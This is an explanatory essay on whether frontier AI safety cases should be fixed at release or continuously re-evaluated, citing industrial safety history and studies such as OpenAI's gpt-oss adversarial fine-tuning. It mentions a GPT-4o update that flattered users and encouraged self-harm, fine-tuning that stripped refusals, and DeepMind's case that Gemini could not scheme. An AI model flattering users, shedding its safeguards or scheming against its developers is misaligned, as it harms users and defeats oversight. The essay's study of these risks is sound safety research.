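# Should AI safety cases be continuously re-evaluated or fixed at release?

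## What a safety case is and what can change after release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, often for a regulator who decides whether they may operate. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The evidence in an AI safety case comes mostly from tests of what a model can do, run with the methods available at the time. The model may then stay in use for a year or more, while people find better ways to work with it. Should the developer re-evaluate the case during that time, and if so, how often?

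### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack". The evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, expert opinion and records of how the company works. The argument explains why that evidence is enough, so good test results without an argument are not a safety case. The assumptions are the conditions under which the conclusion holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses slightly different names for these parts and puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

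The top claim is usually too vague to test, so the developer works down from it to claims that can be tested. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a broad claim into smaller ones that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that the developer cannot check directly with a similar one that they can. For example, a developer cannot observe that a model is bad at finding security flaws in general, but can observe that it fails a particular set of exercises. This substitution is valid only if the exercises and test conditions resemble the real world, which the template records as an assumption. Most problems after release come from assumptions of this kind, because a test that resembles the real world when it is run may no longer do so a year later.

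### From chemical plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) describes how a 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, two years later led to British regulations in 1984. These required manufacturers using certain dangerous substances to show a regulator in writing that they had identified and controlled their major hazards. The regulator could demand improvements but did not formally approve the document.

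The rules for oil and gas platforms were tougher. In July 1988, 167 people died when the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Britain made regulations requiring this in 1992. After a transition that ended in November 1995, nobody could lawfully run a platform in British waters unless HSE, the safety regulator, had accepted its safety case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). Cullen also points out that prosecutors could charge an operator for failing to follow the procedures in its own safety case.

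The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisors vouch for its safety. In August, the British government's AI institute, AISI, announced a programme of safety case "sketches" and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written something similar into their plans for more capable models. By September 2026, the idea had spread from release to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational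 north star".

AI safety cases may have lost part of the practice they were adapted from. Feakins and colleagues write that in older industries a safety case accompanies a system from the start of its development to its decommissioning, whereas the AI versions concentrate on the decision to deploy. They compare this with aviation, where engineers call an aircraft safe because of choices they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one step. The criticism fits the emphasis of the AI work better than its full content. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that the developer keeps updating after deployment, and Goemans and colleagues include a procedure for revising theirs. But these passages are short and leave open how often a safety case should be updated.

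### A simple example

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking exercises before release, and the model solves 20. Each exercise requires breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden string of characters, so a computer can grade the result. The developer has also written a threat model, an account of who could cause harm with the model and by which steps. In this threat model, a person without hacking skills uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software. To learn what score would be worrying, the developer gives the same exercises to people of different skill levels and finds that somebody with basic professional training solves about 50.

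The argument is that a model scoring 20% performs well below a trained beginner, so it cannot turn an unskilled person into one. The case holds as long as the score stays below 50%, which leaves a safety margin of 30 points. The numbers are invented and a real case would cover many more threats, but the structure follows the template of Goemans and colleagues, which also relies on test scores and human baselines.

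### What can change while the weights stay the same

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Even if the developer doesn't change them after release, the 20% can go out of date.

One reason is elicitation, the work of prompting, fine-tuning or otherwise getting a model to show what it can do. The test team found prompts that produced 20%. Somebody else may find better ones, or fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of successful attacks, which changes the copy's weights but not those of the model the developer released. Goemans and colleagues ask testers to continue until no known approach promises a large gain. That is a demanding standard, but which approaches are known depends on the date and on who is testing. Some people keep their improvements to themselves, and a government may have a collection of software flaws that no test team has seen.

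The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can change too. It lets a model run a command, read the error message and try something different, rather than only write out a plan of attack. An attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent and get further than by chatting with the model, which is why the same template treats agents as a separate thing to test. Companies already describe dangerous abilities in terms of what a model can do with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, described what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

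Computing power per answer matters even if nothing else improves. A user can pay for the model to reason longer or to try again. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each exercise on each independent try, its chance of solving a given exercise at least once is 49% with three tries and 59% with four. The fourth try takes the score past the 50% line, though only the spending has increased. Attackers can often benefit from retrying because they can easily tell whether a break-in worked. Extra tries gain nothing, however, if the model always solves the same 20 exercises and never the other 80. Most models probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so a score means little unless the number of tries is also reported.

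So far only the score has changed, but a new threat model can move the 50% line. If criminals invented a method of attack that needed much less skill, a model scoring 15% would already be useful to them. The safety case would then fail, even though the old measurement of 20% would still be accurate. The line can also move up if the owners of power grids fix the flaws that beginners know how to exploit.

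This example doesn't rely on safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, because the developer argued that the model cannot do damage even without them. Many cases do need safeguards, because once a model scores above the line, the developer has to argue that they will stop people from using the ability. That argument weakens whenever somebody publishes a new jailbreak (a way of getting around refusals). Buhl and colleagues recommend that a developer who assumed a certain success rate for refusals should track the actual rate after release.

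The setting in which a model is used can also change. A developer may first offer the model to a few hundred vetted companies and later to everyone, or connect it to systems that it could not previously reach. Publishing the weights is the most drastic change, because anyone can then copy the model, which makes it effectively impossible to take offline. Goemans and colleagues therefore want the original safety case for an open model to anticipate more of what could happen after release.

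A developer can plan for some of this. The sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and requires a new case once the gains exceed the buffer. In the example, the 30 points would be the buffer. Whether that is a large buffer depends on how fast scores rise after release, which people have measured.

### Measuring, revising and deciding

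"Re-evaluating a safety case" can mean measuring again, revising the argument, or changing the decision to deploy. The developer can do any of these without the others.

Suppose the developer repeats the test with a newer scaffold and the model now solves 35 exercises. The measurement has changed and the margin has shrunk by half, but the argument still holds and the deployment doesn't have to change. With the new criminal method, the argument needs revising, and the developer can find that out without another test. If the repeat test instead gives 55%, the original argument no longer holds. The developer might keep the model on sale under a different argument, which concedes that the model has the ability and relies on safeguards to contain it. Or it might restrict access or withdraw the model.

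For new kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues ask for separate evidence that somebody is watching for new threats, that a written procedure exists for revising the case, and that the developer can take the model offline quickly if the case is failing. On the last point, they acknowledge that harm could arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. A company could measure diligently for years and never act on the results. A developer can also decide to act before analysing the problem. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes such a rule in OpenAI's training guidelines, under which discovering a problem that might invalidate the safety case sets off a plan to pause all the affected training runs.

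Re-evaluation also differs from routine monitoring, in which a company tracks what users are doing with its model, including how many harmful requests arrive, how many get through, and which accounts behave strangely. Monitoring can reveal a broken safeguard within hours. It reveals much less about what a patient attacker with a better scaffold could do next month, because that attacker may not have shown up yet or may be running a copy of the model on private machines. Finding that out requires testing the model again.

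Assessing a newly trained model does not re-evaluate the safety case for the old one. The new model has new weights and needs its own safety case, while the old model often stays on sale. Tests of the new model may uncover a prompting method that also works on the old one, but nobody will know that until someone tries it on the old model. When a developer keeps training a model after release, it is less clear whether the result counts as a new model. Buhl and colleagues suggest that each safety case should state beforehand which changes it covers and which require an update.

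### The comparison with accounting

Accountants have long argued over a similar problem. Suppose a bank pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond that pays $30 a year. Soon afterwards, interest rates rise and new bonds of the same kind pay $50 a year, so the price of the old bond falls to about $846. Under historical cost, the bank records what it paid, adjusted by set rules and not by current prices, so its books still show $1,000. Under fair value, also called marking to market, it records what the bond would sell for today and shows a loss of $154. Both figures are reasonable. The bond is worth less now, but the bank will get its $1,000 back if it keeps the bond for the full ten years and the borrower pays. The 20% in the example is like the purchase price, a figure that was correct on a particular date. The comparison is useful because accounting researchers have studied both of the obvious worries,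 that old figures hide losses and that constant revaluation makes people overreact.

### Three answers

Under the first answer, the developer assesses the model once, before release, with a margin wide enough to cover later capability gains, and does not revisit that judgment. Under the second, the developer keeps re-evaluating the model for as long as people can use it, and updates the case whenever methods or threats change. Under the third, the developer reviews the case on set dates and after triggers named in advance, such as a new jailbreak or a large jump in what scaffolds can do.

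## The case for fixing the assessment at release

There are five arguments for assessing a model once, before release, and leaving the judgment alone. First, developers have the most power to hold a model back before anyone uses it. Second, a fixed record is harder to rewrite. Third, a wide safety margin can absorb later gains in capability. Fourth, nobody can recall published weights. Fifth, developers replace models so quickly that evaluators should spend their time on the next one. The first and last arguments are reconstructions of what a supporter could say. The other three have named defenders, at least in part, though most of them also want later checks.

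### Power to withhold a model

Before release, nobody depends on a model, so the developer can delay or cancel it and lose only future sales. Afterwards, customers build products on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives them at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster exit. Evidence of danger is therefore most likely to change the outcome if it arrives before release, and Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases often inform such "go/no go" decisions. On this view, the best evaluators and strictest reviewers should work on the assessment before release, and a promise of later review could do harm, because a committee with doubts about a model due to launch next week might approve it on the grounds that a review three months later will catch any problem.

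However, developers do sometimes reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recounts one case. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A supporter of fixed assessments can answer that this reversal caused little disruption because customers still had a version of GPT-4o to use, and that withdrawing a model with no close substitute would cause far more.

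The claim about the committee is weaker because it is a guess about how people behave, and the opposite is about as plausible. People who expect their decision to be reviewed may take more care over it. Even if the claim is right, a company could address the problem by requiring the full standard of evidence at release, whatever reviews it has planned for later.

### A record that nobody can quietly rewrite

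Suppose a developer writes before release that a score of 50% would mean its model is dangerous, and a year later the model scores 55%. If the developer can revise the safety case, it may find reasons to say the threshold should have been 60%. A fixed record lets outsiders hold the developer to its original threshold.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, comes close to arguing for a fixed assessment. It reviewed the method behind the tests that OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and asked for clear criteria for the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR writes that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not update them for each new model. When discussing these criteria, METR had also planned to mention differences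 between the published study and an earlier draft, but OpenAI asked it to remove the passage because the company treats drafts as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the criteria changed.

But METR also accepts a compromise, in which the developer updates its thresholds regularly and shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. This prevents the developer from changing a threshold after seeing the result, without limiting how often a model can be tested. The developer would also have to keep old versions of the safety case on display, with dates. So the worry about rewriting is a good reason to freeze the record of each assessment, but not to stop making new ones.

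Comparing models sometimes requires new measurements. One of OpenAI's biology tests, ProtocolQA, asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR reports that an early version overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again rather than leave inaccurate scores on record.

### Setting a margin for later gains

To set a safety margin, the developer needs the model's current score, the score at which the case would fail, how long the model will stay in use, and a forecast of how much better people will get at using it. In the example of the hacking exercises, the model scores 20% and the case fails at 50%. If the developer expects better prompts and scaffolds to add 10 points a year, the model will reach 40% after two years, leaving 10 points to spare. If the true rate is 20 points a year, the margin runs out after 18 months. The forecast matters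 at least as much as the original test, and the developer should also allow for errors in that test.

Buhl and colleagues come closest to advocating an assessment fixed at release. Their sample safety case includes an allowance for a year of better prompting and scaffolding, and another for additional training that uses over a tenth of the computing power of the original pre-training. As evidence, they suggest extrapolating from past trends in the gains from such improvements.

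Some gains do follow a predictable curve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) measured how gpt-oss improved on professional-level hacking exercises when it had repeated tries at each one. By extending the curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a rich attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

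New methods are much harder to forecast, because there is no past data on a technique that doesn't exist yet. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a few examples and letting it reason repeatedly can raise its ability well above what the developer advertised. They write that such hidden ability in open-weight models is not well understood. An average over past years would also hide the occasional jumps that break a safety case. A margin forecast from trends is therefore reasonable over months but close to guesswork over several years.

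Somebody has to test the model again to find out when the gains have used up the allowance. A strict supporter of release-time assessment could avoid retesting by giving the case an expiry date and retiring the model on that day, but this would sometimes mean withdrawing a model that is still safe.

The other difficulty is that the most capable models have no room left for such a margin. By August 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. The safety case for such a model depends on its safeguards, so a forecast of test scores doesn't support it.

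### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument for completing the assessment before release is strongest when the developer publishes the model's weights. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month from one popular site. Users can also switch off any filters supplied with the model and train away its refusals. The developer cannot see any of this, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and called the techniques for reducing their risks immature.

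*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should apply stricter capability thresholds to open releases, because an ability that is acceptable in a model kept on a company's own servers may be too dangerous in a file that anyone can copy. It also recommends that developers assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning, as well as how the model behaves as released. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, produced the framework together. It gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through the company's servers, and the weights were released last.

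This gives a developer good reason to do more before release, but later testing still has some value. If evaluators find that a published model is more dangerous than its developer thought, websites can stop hosting it, defenders can prepare for the attacks it makes possible, and the developer can set a stricter limit for its next model. Tse and colleagues themselves say that comparing a model with its rivals at release does not establish how much harm it could do later. The argument hardly applies to models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can still withdraw them.

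### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the possible misuse of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with expert staff and several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

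The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, using 264 exercises like those in the earlier example. The biology data included laboratory procedures with errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. They compared both versions with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both fields, and with three open models from Chinese companies.

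The training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The training made almost no difference in hacking. The model scored below o3 on every test, and it never succeeded in the simulated company networks without hints. Several other ways of drawing out its hacking ability added at most four points.

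OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add to what open models could do in biology, but not by much.

The study was more demanding than the usual check of whether a model refuses bad requests, but it still estimates what an attacker could do with the methods of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that earlier research got better results by letting a model delegate tasks to other models. They also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, which brought no gain. An attacker today could train on solutions from far stronger models, and the 2025 result doesn't show whether that would work.

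METR's review improved the study but was limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

### What later tests of gpt-oss found

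No independent team appears to have published a replication of the fine-tuning experiment. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, so there is also little to compare the experiment with.

The closest thing to a follow-up came in November 2026, when the American company Reflection AI released an open model called Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives test results for Beam and twelve other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. On a test of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all thirteen models scored between 48% and 61%. SecureBio says that 31% is already better than the median expert answering questions in their own field.

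This doesn't refute OpenAI's conclusion. Reflection AI tested the ordinary gpt-oss, without hostile fine-tuning or a web browser. SecureBio has updated the test since 2025, which makes the old and new scores hard to compare. Answering laboratory questions is also different from enabling a novice to make a weapon, which is roughly what OpenAI means by High in biology. But the ordinary gpt-oss, released in 2025, now beats the expert reference on this test, and so does every newer rival model that Reflection AI tried. No one has tested whether a version with hostile fine-tuning would still fall below High with 2026 methods.

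Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss partly by how much it added to the open models already available, but cautioned that a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level. The Beam release illustrates this problem. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" because it did not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models, even though Beam had the highest score of the thirteen on the pathogen test. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, all of them can pass while the overall danger keeps rising. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, which a one-time assessment of a single model cannot replace.

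### How long models stay available

The last argument is about how to use a limited number of evaluators. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the unsolved problems for developers and regulators, and the 14-day limit on METR's recommendations suggests that even the assessment before release can be rushed. If a model will be replaced in a few months, and every retest brings some false alarms to investigate, it seems sensible for evaluators to assess its successor instead.

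Companies do remove models from their consumer apps quickly. OpenAI took GPT-5 out of ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after its launch, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, developers could still use it through the company's programming interface (API). Models last much longer in the API, based on the shutdown dates that OpenAI and Anthropic give. The dates for Claude 3 Opus come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the rest from OpenAI.

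| Model | Date of version | API shutdown date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |

These dates are not always final. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus open to paying subscribers after formally retiring it, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. A margin covering one year of improvements would have run out for every model in the table.

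Supporters of fixed assessments can reply that old models matter less once better ones exist, since an attacker would rather use the newest. This is usually right and is a good reason to test new models first. The argument fails when the newer model has much stronger safeguards. A developer may have released the older model with few protections because it was too weak to be dangerous, and with a modern scaffold it could become easier to misuse than the newer one.

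Open models have no shutdown date. OpenAI is due to remove o3, the model used for comparison in its worst-case study, from the API on December 11, 2026. Copies of gpt-oss will still be in use after that, including at Reflection AI, which used gpt-oss as one of the three graders for some of Beam's biology tests.

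## The case for continuous re-evaluation

A safety case supports its conclusion only while its assumptions hold, and some of them will fail after release as methods and threats change. If nobody revises the case, the developer keeps telling customers and regulators that the model is safe, even though the evidence no longer shows it. Supporters of continuous re-evaluation conclude that the developer should regularly check the assumptions and renew the evidence when one fails.

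### The argument from failed assumptions

A safety case with many assumptions can be fragile even if each one looks sound. Suppose a case needs 20 assumptions to hold, and each has a 5% chance of failing within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all 20 hold for a year is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Over two years it falls to about 13%. These figures are invented, and real assumptions often fail together because one new scaffold can invalidate several at once. The chance that all 20 hold for a year would then be higher than 36%. But a developer who is 95% sure of each assumption can't be 95% sure of the whole case unless the assumptions would all fail together.

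A failed assumption removes a reason for believing that a model is safe, but it doesn't make the model dangerous. If a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and the developer had assumed 99%, the model may still be harmless because attackers need more help than the model can give. Whether the developer has to act depends on the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues put it on the developer, so a case that has lost its support has failed. Someone could reasonably want to shift the burden after release, when withdrawing the model would also hurt the people who depend on it. A failed assumption would then justify little more than an investigation.

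An expiry date for the safety case deals with assumptions that gradually become less reliable, such as those about the quality of prompts, but it doesn't help if a jailbreak appears in the second week.

Sometimes a safety case assumes that a model lacks abilities its developer is working to improve. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to the argument, the model lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) that scheming requires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers want much of what makes up these abilities. An agent that understands its situation gets more work done, and a chatbot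 that can guess what a person is thinking gives better answers.

DeepMind extended the case to the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end this period early. Barrett and colleagues add that tools, memory and a new scaffold can raise a model's situational awareness even when its weights stay the same. They warn that without a procedure for noticing such changes, even a good safety case "degrades silently".

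### How a maintained safety case works

The developer writes down each assumption and links it to a measurable indicator with a limit. When the indicator crosses the limit, the developer finds the claims that depend on the assumption, renews their evidence and reviews the decision to keep the model in use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends also specifying how often to update the indicator, what response a violation requires and by when, and who is responsible for resolving it. The deadline is easy to overlook, but an alarm is of little use if the response comes too late to intervene safely.

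The model in the earlier example solved 20 of 100 hacking exercises and had to stay below 50. Its developer assumed that attackers would have no better scaffold than the test team. As an indicator, the developer could run 30 of the exercises every month with the best published scaffold and set the limit at 40%. If the model solves 13 of the 30 (43%) with a new scaffold in the seventh month, the developer marks the assumption as failed and looks for everything that relied on it. That includes the claim about hacking and perhaps a claim about biology that the team tested with the same old scaffold, but not the measurement of what trained beginners can do.

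The developer then repeats all 100 exercises and gets 46%. The original conclusion still holds, with 4 points to spare. If the score keeps rising as fast as it did over those seven months, that margin will be gone in about a month. Managers could use that month to add safeguards, or restrict the model's access to tools straight away.

Engineers in other fields worked out long ago how to trace the effects of failed evidence or assumptions through a safety case. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They noted that British regulations required railway operators to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate", but that such rules gave little advice on how to do it. In their method, engineers draw the case as a diagram, with lines connecting each claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends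 on. When something fails, they cross it out and follow the lines upward to see which claims are in doubt. They then repair the case downward, from the highest damaged claim to the new evidence.

One worked example is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that it does: tests of the system, and an analysis of its code that put the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, engineers discover a flaw in the software that did the analysis. The 2.7-second figure is now unreliable, which casts doubt on the five-second claim. The tests still support that claim by a comfortable margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker case or fix the analysis later. The simplest repair is to rerun the analysis with corrected software. If the new figure is 2.9 seconds, they update the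 figure, cite the new results and leave the rest of the case unchanged.

The damage stayed small because the case had a margin and a second, independent line of evidence. An AI safety case that relies only on capability tests has no second line, since a better scaffold could invalidate all the tests at once. Under continuous re-evaluation, the margin also gives engineers time to repair the case, whereas in a fixed assessment it is meant to make repairs unnecessary.

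None of this helps if nobody notices that an assumption has failed. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in train cabs. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking. A safety case that relies on them to react is then wrong, even though the equipment works as designed. Kelly and McDermid also suggest that engineers write down why they judged a change harmless, so that later readers can tell a considered decision from an oversight.

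### What AI researchers recommend

Buhl and colleagues advise developers to update a safety case periodically and after specified events, which is closer to a schedule with triggers than to constant testing. They leave the details to further research, accept that developers will have to experiment at first, and suggest that developers may learn from software and self-driving cars.

Barrett and colleagues want the safety case for a frontier model to name what should trigger a re-evaluation, such as a jump in capability or new intelligence about threats. They also want the developer to feed incidents and near misses back into its risk assessment. The developer would state which model version and setting the case covers, and the capability level beyond which it no longer holds.

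Much of the other recent work concerns robots, vehicles and medical software. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that operators track both the system's performance and outside events, such as new regulations and reports of failures. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) combines mathematical checks during design with monitoring during operation, so that engineers can revise the safety case as the system changes. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), describes a design in which a change in operating conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

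These designs have gaps that matter for frontier AI. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report whether the system has broken a limit but don't estimate how likely a failure has become. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak has the same problem, because one filter failure doesn't show how much the risk has grown. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which is about AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring describe individual safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements or to the evidence an auditor would need. Researchers have built many of the parts of a maintained safety case, but there is little evidence that they work together on a frontier model.

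### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006, a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct. The manufacturers had introduced one design flaw when they fitted the original duct in about 1969, another when they extended the system in about 1979, and a third when they added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

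BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire risk from the duct was among them. The ministry's team later rated that risk tolerable. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

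This is weaker evidence for continuous re-evaluation than it may seem. The safety case was wrong from the start and only about 18 months old when the aircraft burned. A yearly review by the same people, who already believed the aircraft was safe, might well have confirmed the safety case.

Some of the Nimrod history supports later checks. A thorough review after each modification might have found the flaws, which went unnoticed for years. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A rule requiring a review after any such failure would have made it harder to ignore. An AI developer might similarly believe that its model is "safe anyway" because it has been on sale for a year without a disaster. That record is weak evidence of safety if attackers have only just obtained the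 scaffold they need.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that safety cases "should be a living thing", and listed the neglect of ageing among the Nimrod case's faults. The Nimrod Review led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement body, credits the Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety. But the ministry is judging its own reforms, which went well beyond updating safety cases.

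### Reactors, cars and medical devices

Operators of licensed nuclear sites in Britain must arrange "periodic and systematic review and reassessment" of their safety cases, usually with a full review every ten years. They must also justify the safety of a modification when they make one, so a case can change between reviews. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, lists problems that inspectors have found in practice. Some safety cases describe an ageing plant as it was when new, or don't account for the combined effect of many modifications. Some operators set aside a margin for one uncertainty and then use it to cover another. Operators usually consider incidents as part of the periodic reviews, and the regulator wants a more direct link between incidents and the current safety case. These problems suggest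 that a fixed schedule has not been enough, even in an industry where technology changes slowly.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, comes closest to continuous re-evaluation. It requires companies to attach safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case, and each indicator compares a measurement with a limit. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how this is supposed to work. Some indicators count past incidents, but the standard doesn't let a company rely on those alone. Others give early warning, for example by counting how often a backup system switches on unexpectedly. When an indicator crosses its limit, the company looks for the cause and may update the software, lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case,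 ground the fleet.

If a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, the claim attached to it is false, but a claim can also fail in ways its indicator doesn't detect. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose additional indicators to check the original ones. One detects accidents that had no early warning. Another detects new violations that arrive before analysts have finished with the previous ones, which means the safety team can't keep up. They call the limits of safety performance indicators "not well studied" and had not yet validated their own proposals.

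In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can have future changes authorised in advance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the intended changes, how it will test them and their possible risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The maker's own decision to change the product triggers this process. A similar plan would therefore suit an AI developer that expects to retrain its model, but it wouldn't address a new scaffold built by an outsider.

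Catching external changes requires monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes one example, ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical imaging software across several healthcare facilities. Specialists review the findings and follow up on them. There is little evidence yet on whether change control plans make patients safer.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Their effect on accidents is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and nobody can compare two otherwise identical nuclear industries, one with safety cases and one without. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, suggest working out which needs safety cases are meant to meet and how they meet them, as well as measuring the results. For now, the argument for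 keeping safety cases up to date rests mostly on engineers' judgment and on the reasoning that a safety case can stop being valid when its assumptions fail.

### Whether constant updating becomes paperwork

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a safety case written only to satisfy a requirement is likely to become "shelf-ware". People produce such safety cases after they have made the important decisions, and they look for evidence that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues call this danger "paper safety". If developers had to update their safety cases constantly, they might just produce more paper safety.

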